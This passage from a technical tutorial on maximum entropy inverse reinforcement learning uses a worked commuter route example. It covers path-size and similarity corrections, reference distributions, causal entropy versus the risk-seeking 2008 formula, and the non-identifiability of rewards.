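where the sum runs over the road links a in route i, Lₐ and Lᵢ are the lengths of the link and the route, and Nₐ is the number of listed routes that use the link. The study adds log PS to the return, which multiplies the route's weight in the exponential formula by PS.

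Suppose the two variants of B share three of their four equal segments and no other routes overlap. Each variant has a path size of ¾ × ½ + ¼ × 1 = 0.625, so together they count as 1.25 options rather than two. The weight on turns is then −1.160, much closer to the original −1.099, and C's probability is 0.174. If the variants shared all four segments, they would count as one option and we would get the original answer.

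The correction also depends on which routes are listed. An absurd detour that shares three segments with C would reduce C's path size to 0.625, even if nobody took it. *Path Size Logit route choice models* identifies this as a serious problem, because real networks have many long routes that no sensible driver would consider.

Leaving routes off the list can distort the fitted weights more. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, simulated travellers on a small network with 15 paths and a true weight of −2.00 on travel time. They fitted the logit to lists of 5, 8, 12 and all 15 paths, adding the path a traveller chose whenever the list lacked it. The full list gave a weight of −2.15 and the list of 12 gave −2.06. With the two shorter lists, the fitting procedure did not converge and returned weights of 3.35 and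 2.00, as if travellers liked long journeys, because several slower paths were on the list only for trips where someone took them. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) cites this sensitivity to the list as a reason researchers turned to models of road-by-road choices.

The best known of these is the recursive logit. Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom show in *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set* that it is equivalent to a logit over infinitely many paths. Zimmermann and Frejinger point out that it is also equivalent to the 2008 model of Ziebart and colleagues, which arose independently in machine learning. Both models use the routes in the network as options, so the analyst no longer has to guess which routes drivers consider. But they still treat overlapping routes as independent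 alternatives, and their predictions still change if the map shows one street as two.

Fosgerau and his co-authors proposed a correction called link size, which serves the same purpose as path size and uses the expected traffic on each link. According to *Incorporating graph neural network into route choice model* (2025), the analyst must fix some weights before calculating link size and repeat the calculation for every origin-destination pair. A nested version of the recursive logit is more flexible because, as Tran and colleagues explain, it lets the scale of the random terms vary from link to link. It is also much slower to fit. Zimmermann and Frejinger report that on a cycling network of about 42,000 links, the plain model took one hour and the nested one took 336 hours.

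### Similar trajectories in robotics

Robots face an extreme form of the problem, because an arm can move a cup across a table along a continuum of paths, each with countless near-duplicates. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed dividing each trajectory's exponential weight by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

p(τ) ∝ exp(θ·f(τ)) / Σ s(τ, τ′).

The similarity s(τ, τ′) is highest when two trajectories have the same features, and it falls along a bell curve as the distance between their features grows. If several trajectories have identical features and no others are nearby, they together have the probability that a single option would have.

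Bobu and colleagues tested the idea by showing online participants a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group of 40 could go around it by equally long paths on the left or right, and 47.5% went left. Another 37 people had two more paths on the right, similar to the first and equally long. The exponential model predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, while LESS predicted that it would stay at 47.5%. In fact, 41% went left, as though the three right-hand paths counted as about 1.3 options.

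A statistical test rejected the exponential model's prediction at the 5% level but did not reject LESS's. With only 37 people, though, the margin of error around the 41% figure spans roughly 25% to 57%, and the test treated the predictions as exact even though they came from only 40 people. The result is good evidence that similar paths count for less than separate ones, but it does little to show that they count as one.

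It is less clear that LESS infers rewards better. In simulations, each model recovered the reward more accurately from demonstrations it had generated, so the benefit depends on which model describes people. Twelve volunteers then guided a robot arm carrying a mug, for example to keep it away from a laptop. Their true rewards were unknown, so Bobu and colleagues measured how much the inferred reward varied with the random sample of alternative trajectories used to compute Z. In the laptop task, LESS was more consistent when learning from one person with samples of 100 trajectories or fewer. With larger samples there was no clear difference, and the exponential model was more consistent when the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations.

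LESS also needs features that differ between routes. If turns are the only feature, B and C look like duplicates, so LESS with a narrow bell curve counts them as one option, and the weight on turns becomes −0.834. Splitting B then doesn't change the weight, but C falls from 0.134 to 0.089 because it shares probability with two variants of B instead of with B alone. Bobu and colleagues also allow similarity to be measured on the trajectories themselves, which would separate B from C but requires deciding how far apart two roads must be to count as different.

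*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) formalises the problem as a requirement for methods that learn a reward from people's comparisons of alternatives. The requirement is that adding near-copies of existing alternatives should not change the learned reward much. This is stricter than requiring the best alternative to stay the same. For example, splitting B in two leaves A as the most likely route but moves the weight from −1.099 to −1.333.

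### Choosing a reference distribution

The standard reply to the objection is to measure uncertainty relative to a reference distribution q. Instead of maximising entropy, we minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q among the distributions p that match the averages. The same derivation as before gives

p(τ) = q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)).

If q is uniform, this is ordinary maximum entropy. Path size and LESS also fit the formula, because each multiplies the exponential by a weight that does not depend on θ.

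Splitting B now leaves the answer unchanged if we also split its reference probability. With ¼ for each of A, C and D and ⅛ for each variant of B, the weight on turns is again −1.099 and C's probability is again 3/16. Halpern and Koller prove that, in general, the answer stays the same when the description changes if and only if the reference distributions for the two descriptions agree.

The question is then where q comes from. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) derives it from a baseline policy, so that q(τ) is the probability that an agent following this policy produces trajectory τ. Snoswell and colleagues show that this method and maximum entropy IRL are the same model with different choices of q, since maximum entropy IRL has no baseline policy and its q reflects only the environment's dynamics.

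Arora and Doshi describe an uninformed baseline as effectively uniform over trajectories. A policy that picks every action with equal probability fits this description if all trajectories have the same length and every state offers the same number of actions. On a road network, however, the probability of each route depends on the junctions. If the driver commits to B before the street divides, each variant gets half of B's reference probability, which is what we want. If the two variants are separate exits from the first junction, each gets the same reference probability as A.

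The baseline can instead describe what people normally do, which changes the meaning of the weights. Suppose drivers in general use A, B, C and D in the proportions 9, 3, 3 and 1. They average 0.5 turns, as our driver does, so using their habits as q gives our driver a weight of zero. This means that our driver avoids turns as much as other drivers do, not that the driver is indifferent to them. In general, multiplying q by exp(c·f) lowers every fitted weight by the corresponding component of c and leaves the predictions unchanged. Any other change in q affects the predictions too.

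If we could choose q freely, we could get any distribution that matches the averages by using it as the reference. For example, if q were half A and half B, the result would also be half A and half B. The reference therefore needs independent support, such as records of other drivers or a physical measure of overlap. Boularias and colleagues tested their method on a simulated racetrack, a grid and a ball-and-cup toy, mainly to show that it could learn from sampled trajectories without a model of the environment. We can't use good results on those tests to decide which reference suits a commuter.

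### Trajectories or policies

The modeller can also choose what the distribution is over. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2018) mentions an alternative formulation that maximises the entropy of a distribution over policies. This is attractive in practice because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, while the number of deterministic policies, which fix one action for each state, is large but does not depend on trajectory length.

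The two formulations can disagree even when they match the same averages. Suppose the driver's first junction has three exits. Straight on is route A, a right turn is route B, and a left turn leads to a second junction, where the driver goes straight for C or turns again for D. A deterministic policy specifies one of three exits at the first junction and one of two at the second, so there are six policies. Two of them produce A, because a driver on A never reaches the second junction and the choice there has no effect. Two produce B for the same reason, while C and D are each produced by one policy.

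Maximising entropy over the six policies gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.558, 0.255, 0.128 and 0.058, with a weight of −0.782 on turns. B is now twice as likely as C, although both have one turn. The extra probability comes from counting policies separately when they differ only in what the driver would do at a junction the driver does not visit. No observation of the driver's trips could distinguish these policies.

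In a network like this, where outcomes are certain and no trip passes the same junction twice, entropy over policies gives the same result as relative entropy with a baseline that makes every exit from a junction equally likely. Neither version is more neutral. But if a learner observes only trips, it is hard to see why avoiding a junction with many exits should make a route more probable.

### Features left off the list

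The list of features also affects the answer, because it can hide a preference. Suppose the driver's 16 trips consist of nine on A, six on B, none on C and one on D. The average is still 0.5 turns, so the model still gives C a probability of 3/16. Under the model, the probability that none of 16 trips uses C is (13/16)¹⁶, or about 0.036. We would have been equally surprised if B had been missing, so the probability of a result this surprising is roughly twice that, and the evidence that the driver prefers B to C is only suggestive. But the model cannot represent such a preference, however many trips the log contains.

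The obvious fix is to add a feature. If the driver likes the bakery on B, we can count trips that pass it and match their observed share of 6/16. If we suspect that something on C puts the driver off, we can count trips on C. We can also use both features. The log loss in the table is for the 16 observed trips.

| Features | Weight on turns | A | B | C | D | Log loss per trip (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
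| Turns | −1.099 | 0.563 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.063 | 1.125 |
| Turns, use of B | −1.724 | 0.516 | 0.375 | 0.092 | 0.016 | 0.996 |
| Turns, use of C | −0.834 | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.901 |
| Turns, use of B, use of C | −1.099 | 0.563 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.865 |

Adding the bakery feature makes the absence of C unsurprising, since 16 trips without C now have a probability of 0.21. It also makes the inferred dislike of turning much stronger. Six of the driver's eight turns were on the way past the bakery, and the original model could account for them only by a greater tolerance for turns. Adding a feature for C instead weakens the inferred dislike. So omitting a feature can distort the weights on the remaining features, and the same log can be explained by adding different features that imply distortions in opposite directions.

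Adding features also makes the weights harder to estimate. The bakery feature raises the standard error of the turn weight from 0.41 with turns alone to 0.69, because we can no longer learn much about turns from trips on B. Each extra weight also adds about 0.031 nats to the expected loss on new trips. The bakery feature lowers the loss on the observed trips by 0.129 nats, so it seems worth adding if we had the bakery in mind beforehand. But if we searched a list of streets for the feature that fits best, we would expect about one irrelevant street in twenty to do as well by chance.

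The feature for C fits the log better than the bakery feature does. But its observed average is zero, so its weight goes to minus infinity, and the first trip on C would produce an infinite loss. Boularias and colleagues match the averages only approximately, which keeps the weight finite. However, each additional feature with a non-zero weight then increases the possible gap between the model's expected return and the driver's.

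With both street features, the model reproduces the log exactly. Three averages and the requirement that the probabilities add up to one determine all four probabilities, so the result depends on the choice of features and not on maximum entropy. On a city map, a feature for every street would bring back much of the problem with raw frequencies, since the model would give every street missing from the log a probability of zero.

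However, a well-chosen feature can keep arbitrary divisions of the map from changing the other weights. If we match the share of trips that use B and then split B into two variants, B's total probability stays at 0.375, C's stays at 0.092 and the weight on turns stays at −1.724. Only the weight on using B changes, falling by log 2, from 1.404 to 0.711, to offset the extra variant.

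## What changes when actions have uncertain outcomes?

So far, the driver's choices have determined the whole trip, so any distribution over trajectories could come from some policy. On a real trip, chance also determines part of the trajectory. Maximising entropy over trajectories then mixes uncertainty about the driver's choices with uncertainty about their outcomes.

Suppose route B crosses a railway, and the barrier is down on half the mornings. The driver can't see it until too late to choose another route. A lowered barrier adds a short wait but no turns. If we record the barrier's position, B becomes two trajectories with one turn each, and ordinary entropy treats them like the two variants of B on the new map. Matching an average of 0.5 turns gives B a probability of 0.283 and C only 0.142. The driver seems to favour the railway, although B and C differ only by a barrier the driver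 doesn't control.

### Separating the driver's uncertainty from the world's

The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor: the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for their outcomes. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so with a fixed start the entropy splits into two parts:

H(trajectory) = Σ H(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + Σ H(aₜ | sₜ).

The first sum is the state transition entropy, the average uncertainty about the next state given the current state and action. The second is the causal entropy, the average uncertainty about each action given the state the agent is in. Gleave and Toyer use this split to show that maximising the total favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky results.

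On the railway map, only route B has a random outcome, so the transition entropy is p(B) × log 2. The original distribution, with 3/16 each for B and C, has a causal entropy of 1.125 nats and a transition entropy of 0.130, for a total of 1.255. The distribution that favours B has a causal entropy of 1.091 and a transition entropy of 0.196, for a total of 1.287. Its ordinary entropy, which is this total, is higher even though the driver's own choices are less uncertain. Maximising the causal entropy alone gives the original distribution again.

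Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, proposed this change. They borrowed the quantity from information theory, where engineers use it to study communication channels with feedback. Their definition does not require the policy to depend only on the current state. It starts from the causally conditioned probability

P(A‖S) = Π P(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

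which conditions each action on everything that has happened so far. The causal entropy is the average of −log P(A‖S).

The ordinary conditional probability of the actions given the states would also use later states. If we know that the car ended up at the level crossing, we know that the driver took B. Later states can therefore remove all uncertainty about a choice that was open when the driver made it, so the conditional entropy is never larger than the causal entropy.

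### The 2008 formula and the risky shortcut

Ziebart and colleagues had already tried to deal with chance in their 2008 paper. They imagined drawing, before the trip begins, an outcome for every action in every state. Once we fix the draw, the world is deterministic and the exponential formula applies, so the full model averages that formula over all possible draws. This is usually impossible to compute. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same for every draw, which gives

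p(τ) ≈ exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ) × Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The risk-seeking bias in the 2008 method's formula arises when the outcomes of an action have different returns. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that compares IRL with models from economics, attributes the bias to transition entropy instead, but the product of transition probabilities removes any bonus for randomness itself. On the railway map, each of B's two trajectories gets half the usual weight, so B and C have equal probabilities again.

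Gleave and Toyer illustrate it with an example they simplified from Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). An agent can take a safe route that always earns 1, or a shortcut that earns 1 or −100 with equal chance. Without discounting, the formula gives the following probabilities.

| Trajectory | Return | Chance of this outcome | Weight | Probability |
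|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 1 | 1 | e | 2/3 |
| Shortcut succeeds | 1 | ½ | ½e | 1/3 |
| Shortcut fails | −100 | ½ | ½e⁻¹⁰⁰ | about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |

According to the formula, the agent takes the shortcut on a third of trips and almost never fails. No policy could achieve this, because the shortcut fails half the time. An agent that took it on a third of trips would fail on one trip in six and have an average return of −15.8, while the formula predicts an average of 1.

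Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the transition probabilities into the exponent, where each one adds log P to the return. Under the formula, the agent can seemingly ensure that the shortcut succeeds by giving up log 2, or 0.693, of return. If success earned 10 instead of 1, the formula would give the successful shortcut a probability above 99.9%, although no policy can raise it above 50%. Their version includes discounting, which makes the longer safe route less attractive. If the safe reward arrives one step later, a discount factor below about 0.31 makes the formula favour the shortcut.

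The partition function is far from constant here. It is about 2e in draws where the shortcut would succeed and about e in draws where it would fail. But even the exact average over draws would have the same flaw. Under that average, the agent takes the shortcut with probability ¼, and the shortcut almost always succeeds when taken, because within each draw the agent chooses as if it knew the outcome. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey object to this use of future information.

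The same optimism appears more widely in methods that treat planning as statistical inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains that exact inference assumes unrealistic control over the environment, so an agent following it may take extreme risks as long as a high reward is possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism an artefact, because inference replaces the true transition probabilities with ones that favour good outcomes.

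### Soft value iteration

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey instead keep the true transition probabilities and choose only the policy. They maximise the causal entropy subject to feature matching. As before, we add the constraint with a vector of multipliers θ. For fixed θ, the policy must then maximise

the expected sum of θ·f(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where f(s, a) is the contribution of a single step to the feature counts.

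We can solve this backwards from the end of the trip. Suppose we already know V(s′), the best achievable total from each possible next state s′. Taking action a in state s is then worth

Q(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

with the sum over the next states. The policy in state s has to maximise Σ π(a | s)(Q(s, a) − log π(a | s)), an expected value plus an entropy. This is the problem we solved for whole trajectories, with actions in place of paths, so it has the same kind of solution:

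π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a).

V is zero at the destination. Soft value iteration repeats the two calculations from there back to the start, which gives the whole policy. A forward pass through the true transition probabilities then gives the expected feature counts. The gradient for θ is again the average feature counts in the demonstrations minus the expected counts.

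In the shortcut example, the safe route has a value of 1 and the shortcut has an expected value of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−100) = −49.5. The causal model therefore gives the shortcut a probability of about exp(−50.5), or 10⁻²².

The causal model averages the values of the possible outcomes, while the 2008 formula averages their exponentials and then takes the logarithm, so a disastrous outcome may barely lower the result if another outcome is very good. If the values differ only slightly, the 2008 result exceeds the causal one by about half the variance of the values. For a coin toss between 1 and 0.9, the difference is about 0.001. The assumption of limited randomness is therefore reasonable when little depends on chance.

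A more ordinary risk, between these extremes, shows how large the error is. Suppose the barrier is down on half of mornings and now forces a detour with two extra turns, so route B has three turns on those mornings and one on the others. The driver still averages 0.5 turns per trip, including detours. The table shows both models fitted exactly to that average.

| Trajectory | Turns | 2008 formula | Causal model |
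|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.599 | 0.643 |
| B, barrier up | 1 | 0.105 | 0.036 |
| B, barrier down | 3 | 0.013 | 0.036 |
| C | 1 | 0.210 | 0.214 |
| D | 2 | 0.073 | 0.071 |
| Weight on turns | | −1.050 | −1.099 |
| Average turns according to the model | | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Average turns if a driver follows its policy | | 0.592 | 0.500 |

The weights are similar, but under the 2008 formula the barrier is down on only about one in nine trips along B. A driver who chose routes using the formula's probabilities would find the barrier down more often than that and would average 0.592 turns. The average calculated from the formula matches the demonstrated one, but the driver's average does not, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal return no longer applies to the policy.

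The program that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 partly avoids this problem because its forward pass uses the true transition probabilities, so it counts what would happen to a driver who followed the policy. But those counts do not give the exact gradient for the formula. Snoswell and colleagues corrected the gradient and traced part of the discrepancy to how the program handles chance. Exact gradients fit the formula better, but the formula still describes trips that no driver could produce.

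Luck also affects the demonstrations. Suppose three of the four logged attempts at the risky shortcut succeeded, and we count successes and failures as separate features. No policy can match both counts, because the shortcut succeeds and fails equally often on average under every policy. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey note that the problem disappears if we calculate the demonstrated averages with the model's transition probabilities, or match them only approximately.

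Economists had the same equations more than two decades earlier. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, John Rust's 1987 model applies the random terms of the multinomial logit to each action instead of to whole routes. The agent sees these terms, which are hidden from the researcher, and always takes the best action. If the terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the researcher sees the agent choose actions with exactly the probabilities given by soft value iteration.

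In Rust's model, the entropy bonus is the average hidden term of the chosen action. A driver rarely takes D, so on the days when the driver takes D, its hidden term must be unusually large. Here the driver acts on reasons the researcher cannot see, such as an errand, and not from a taste for unpredictability or by mistake. We cannot tell from behaviour alone which of these explanations is right.

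### Equal returns with unequal probabilities

In the deterministic model, two routes with the same return always have the same probability. In the railway table, C and B with the barrier up both have one turn, yet the causal model makes C six times as likely. Multiplying the policy's probabilities along a trajectory by the environment's shows why:

p(τ) = Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × exp(θ·f(τ) − V(s₀) − L(τ)),

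where s₀ is the starting state and

L(τ) = Σ (V(sₜ₊₁) − the average of V over the possible outcomes of aₜ).

L measures luck, and is positive when outcomes were better than the agent could expect and negative when they were worse. If every outcome is certain, L is zero and the transition probabilities are all one, so the probability of a trajectory is exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = exp V(s₀). The causal model therefore reduces to the trajectory formula, as Gleave and Toyer prove.

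The probability of B with the barrier up is halved because the barrier is up only half the time. It is also divided by three because the driver was lucky and made no extra turns instead of the expected one, a difference worth 1.099. B with the barrier down is exactly as likely, despite having two more turns, because the driver made the same decision on both mornings and the barrier was equally likely to be up or down. The 2008 paper claimed that equal returns mean equal probabilities only for the deterministic case, but readers can easily miss that restriction.

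The 2008 formula leaves out L. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) compared the formula with the behaviour of an agent that follows soft value iteration. They concluded that it implies a myopic demonstrator, who chooses each action by its immediate reward, as if the value function were constant. A constant value function would make L zero, but L is also zero whenever all the possible outcomes of each action have the same value, which is always true in a deterministic network. A driver there can plan many junctions ahead and still fit the formula exactly. The paper is right that the formula is inconsistent with a planning agent when chance matters, but optimism describes the behaviour in the shortcut example better than short-sightedness does.

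### Staying close to the dynamics

Snoswell and colleagues call the original derivation of the 2008 formula heuristic and give an exact one. They minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence as before, with a reference distribution q(τ) proportional to the transition probabilities alone. The solution is the 2008 formula, so they interpret the model as staying as close as possible to the environment's natural dynamics while matching the demonstrations.

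Staying close still allows the model to change the odds, as it does with the barrier. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) makes the general point that the best distribution over paths may not split into a policy and the true dynamics. Suppose we require that it does. Then p(τ) is the product of the policy's probabilities and the transition probabilities, and the latter cancel in the divergence. Apart from a constant, we are left with

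Σ p(τ) log(p(τ)/q(τ)) = the expected sum of log π(aₜ | sₜ),

which is minus the causal entropy. Minimising the divergence is now the same as maximising the causal entropy.

The same objective therefore leads to both models, depending on whether we allow the odds to change. Ziebart and colleagues had taken a step in this direction in their 2009 paper on human behaviour. They maximised entropy relative to an "uncontrolled" distribution of trajectories, which gave a recursion that averages over next states inside the exponent. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* removes the optimism in a similar way, by fixing the dynamics and searching for the policy whose trajectories come closest to the exact inference result. A modeller who knows how often the barrier is down has no reason to use a different probability.

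### Is the problem convex?

Maximising causal entropy is a convex problem, the kind in which every local optimum is a global one, in some variables but not in others. Gleave and Toyer write that it is not convex in general, while Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey use different variables and can rely on its convexity.

Suppose a driver can reach a second junction only by turning at the first, and we know that the driver turns at both on one trip in sixteen. If u and v are the probabilities of turning at the two junctions, the constraint is uv = 1/16. One policy satisfies this by always turning at the first junction and turning at the second with probability 1/16. Another does the reverse. Averaging the two policies junction by junction gives u = v = 17/32, so the driver would turn at both on 28% of trips. The policies that satisfy the constraint therefore do not form a convex set.

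The causally conditioned probabilities P(A‖S) describe whole sequences of actions. Both policies give the sequence "turn, turn" a probability of 1/16, and so does their average. This average corresponds to turning at the first junction with probability 17/32 and at the second with probability 2/17, which multiply to 1/16. The constraints are linear in P(A‖S) and the causal entropy is concave in it, so the earlier argument for a single maximum still holds. We can then recover each action's probability from the solution.

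*Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) reports that maximising causal entropy has the advantage of a convex formulation, whereas maximising an entropy conditioned on later states is a nonconvex problem even when the agent can see the state fully.

### Forecasting one action at a time

The worst-case argument for maximum entropy also extends to random outcomes. A forecaster now predicts each action from what has already happened, then sees the action and its outcome before predicting the next one. The penalty is the sum of the log losses on the actions. The theorem of Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey is that the maximum causal entropy policy achieves

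min over P(A‖S) of max over P̃(A‖S) of −Σ P̃(A, S) log P(A‖S),

where P̃ is the driver's true behaviour. The maximum is over all behaviour that matches the demonstrated averages under the known transition probabilities.

The proof follows the one for a single forecast, with one extra step to account for luck. The causal model's loss on a trajectory is V(s₀) − θ·f(τ) + L(τ), where L(τ) is the luck term. This term averages to zero for any driver who faces the true odds, however they choose their routes, so the expected loss is V(s₀) − θ·f̄ for every driver with the demonstrated averages. On the map with the railway detour, the expected loss is 0.991 nats for anyone who averages 0.5 turns.

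Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey point out that models that maximise joint or conditional entropy and then average over future states lack this guarantee. The guarantee does require the right transition probabilities, though. If the railway runs fewer trains and the barrier is up on most mornings, a driver who sometimes takes B finds it up more often than the model predicts. The expected loss for an average of 0.5 turns is then above 0.991. *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* applies the same approach to estimating how an unknown environment responds to actions.

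### Drivers who affect one another

Drivers' choices affect traffic, though not the railway barrier. A mean-field game models a population so large that no individual noticeably changes the distribution of people across states, though each person responds to it. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) extends maximum causal entropy to such populations. It uses the long-run average reward per step, which suits behaviour that continues indefinitely and needs no discount factor.

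Their learner knows the population's stable distribution μ and its long-run feature averages. It looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy per step that matches the averages and keeps the population at μ. They replace the policy with ν(s, a), the share of time an agent spends in state s taking action a. The population distribution fixes the total for each state, so π(a | s) = ν(s, a)/μ(s), and the causal entropy per step is

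−Σ ν(s, a) log(ν(s, a)/μ(s)).

This is concave in ν and the constraints are linear, so the problem is convex again. For rewards that are linear in the features, Alkır and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a fixed step size works.

Alkır and colleagues also allow much more flexible rewards, for which they need soft value iteration. With discounting, each round of the iteration shrinks any error in the values by at least the discount factor, so it always converges. Without discounting, this argument fails, and the values are determined only up to an added constant. They restore convergence by assuming that the transition probabilities share a common part across all states and actions. Subtracting this part leaves probabilities that add up to less than one, which shrink errors much as a discount factor would.

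In simulations of malware spreading through a network and of consumers choosing products, the method recovered policies that closely matched the demonstrated ones. In a real city, the learner would have to estimate the population's distribution from data, and drivers might not have settled into a stable pattern.

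## Does the principle settle which reward function is the true one?

Maximum entropy selects one distribution over trajectories, but the literature is inconsistent on whether it also selects one reward function. Gleave and Toyer write that the principle can "break ties between these reward functions". Snoswell and colleagues say that it gives a unique set of parameters and so resolves the ambiguity of the reward. Ziebart and colleagues also say in their 2007 abstract that the method removes the ambiguity about reward functions, but they add in the next sentence that the demonstrator's exact reward may be "unrecoverable (without ambiguity) from the available data".

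The abstract's two statements are consistent if they concern different things. If no feature is redundant, the method returns one weight vector, but the driver's actual reward may be different. Bayesian IRL assigns probabilities to rewards, as Gleave and Toyer point out. The maximum entropy method doesn't, although *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes it that way.

### When two weight vectors predict the same trips

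Suppose again that every outcome is certain and all trajectories start at the same place. Two weight vectors θ and θ′ then give the same distribution over trajectories exactly when (θ′ − θ)·f(τ) is the same for every feasible trajectory τ.

To prove this, take the logarithm of the exponential formula for each vector and subtract:

log p′(τ) − log p(τ) = (θ′ − θ)·f(τ) − log Z(θ′) + log Z(θ).

If the distributions are the same, the left side is zero for every trajectory, so (θ′ − θ)·f(τ) equals log Z(θ′) − log Z(θ), which doesn't depend on τ. Conversely, if (θ′ − θ)·f(τ) equals some constant c for every trajectory, switching from θ to θ′ multiplies both Z and every numerator by exp(c), so the factor cancels and the distribution stays the same.

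A bonus of 1 per segment passes this test, since all four of our driver's routes have four segments. No amount of data from these routes can reveal the bonus. The gradient for its weight is the demonstrated number of segments minus the expected number, which is 4 − 4 = 0 whatever the weights are. If the program starts the weight at zero, it will stay there, and a penalty on large weights will push any other starting value to zero. A reader could easily mistake the zero for evidence that the driver doesn't mind distance.

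The bonus matters when the driver moves to a new town, where one route to work has two segments and no turns and another has six segments and one turn. Without the bonus, the returns are 0 and −1.099, so the short route is three times as likely as the long one. With the bonus, the returns are 2 and 4.901, and the long route is about 18 times as likely as the short one. Replacing the bonus with a penalty of 0.5 per segment would fit the old trips equally well and make the short route about 22 times as likely. We therefore cannot predict from the old trips which route the driver will take in the new town.

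Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the weight changes that have no effect on behaviour are the same whatever the starting weights. A modeller can therefore look for them before collecting demonstrations, by setting all the weights to zero and checking whether some combination of the features has no variance across trajectories. Here the number of segments is the same in every trajectory, so changing its weight has no effect on behaviour.

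### Additions that cancel along the way

Potential shaping is the best-known way to change a reward without changing behaviour. We give each place s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Along a whole trip, the additions are

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so all trips from home to work gain the same amount. By the test above, their probabilities stay the same.

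With a discount factor γ, the addition becomes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Gleave and Toyer prove that this addition leaves the maximum causal entropy policy unchanged for any transition probabilities. It lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), and the policy depends only on the differences between those values.

In the old town, the bonus of 1 per segment is a case of potential shaping. A place's potential is its distance from home in segments, so it rises by 1 with each segment and reaches 4 at work. In the new town, the driver can reach work in two segments or six, so no single potential for work would reproduce the bonus. Whether a change to the reward affects behaviour can therefore depend on the map.

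### One free number for every state

Cao and colleagues describe the whole set of rewards that fit a given policy. They multiply the entropy bonus by a noise level λ, so the policy from soft value iteration becomes

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

Writing out Q(s, a) as the immediate reward r(s, a) plus the discounted average value of the next state, and rearranging, gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

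where v stands for the values V. Their theorem is that v can be any function of the state. For each choice of v, the formula gives exactly one reward that has π as its optimal policy and v as its values, provided that π gives every action some probability.

The behaviour determines the first term of the formula and leaves one free number for each state. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent values, which leaves n numbers free. If the states are the road segments of a city like Pittsburgh, n is more than 300,000.

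At each junction, the driver's choice depends on the immediate reward plus the value of what comes later. We can infer the sum from the choice, but not how much comes from each part.

We can see this in the layout with two junctions in a row, where the driver turns a quarter of the time at each junction and otherwise goes straight. Without discounting, and with λ = 1 and a value of zero at work, all three rewards in the table produce exactly this behaviour.

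| Value of first and second junction | First junction: straight, turn | Second junction: straight, turn | Turns at first junction after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.575, 0.288 | 0, −1.099 | 0, −1.099 | 31% |
| 0, 0 | −0.288, −1.386 | −0.288, −1.386 | 25% |
| 1, 3 | −2.288, −3.386 | 2.712, 1.614 | 87% |

The last column shows what happens if the city rebuilds the straight-on road at the first junction so that it leads directly to work. Turning there still leads to the second junction. If the rewards stay the same, the odds of turning become exp(v)/3, where v is the value of the second junction. In the last row, the driver would turn at the first junction to collect the large rewards at the second.

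Cao and colleagues compare this problem to the Lucas critique in economics. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when policy changes, so a model fitted to their old behaviour can mislead whoever is planning the change.

Maximum entropy can't choose between the rows of the table, because it compares distributions by their entropy and all three rewards lead to the same distribution over trips. Only the first row remains once we decide to consider only rewards that are a fixed weight times the number of turns. The uniqueness that Snoswell and colleagues describe therefore comes from the feature list.

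### Random outcomes and continuous spaces

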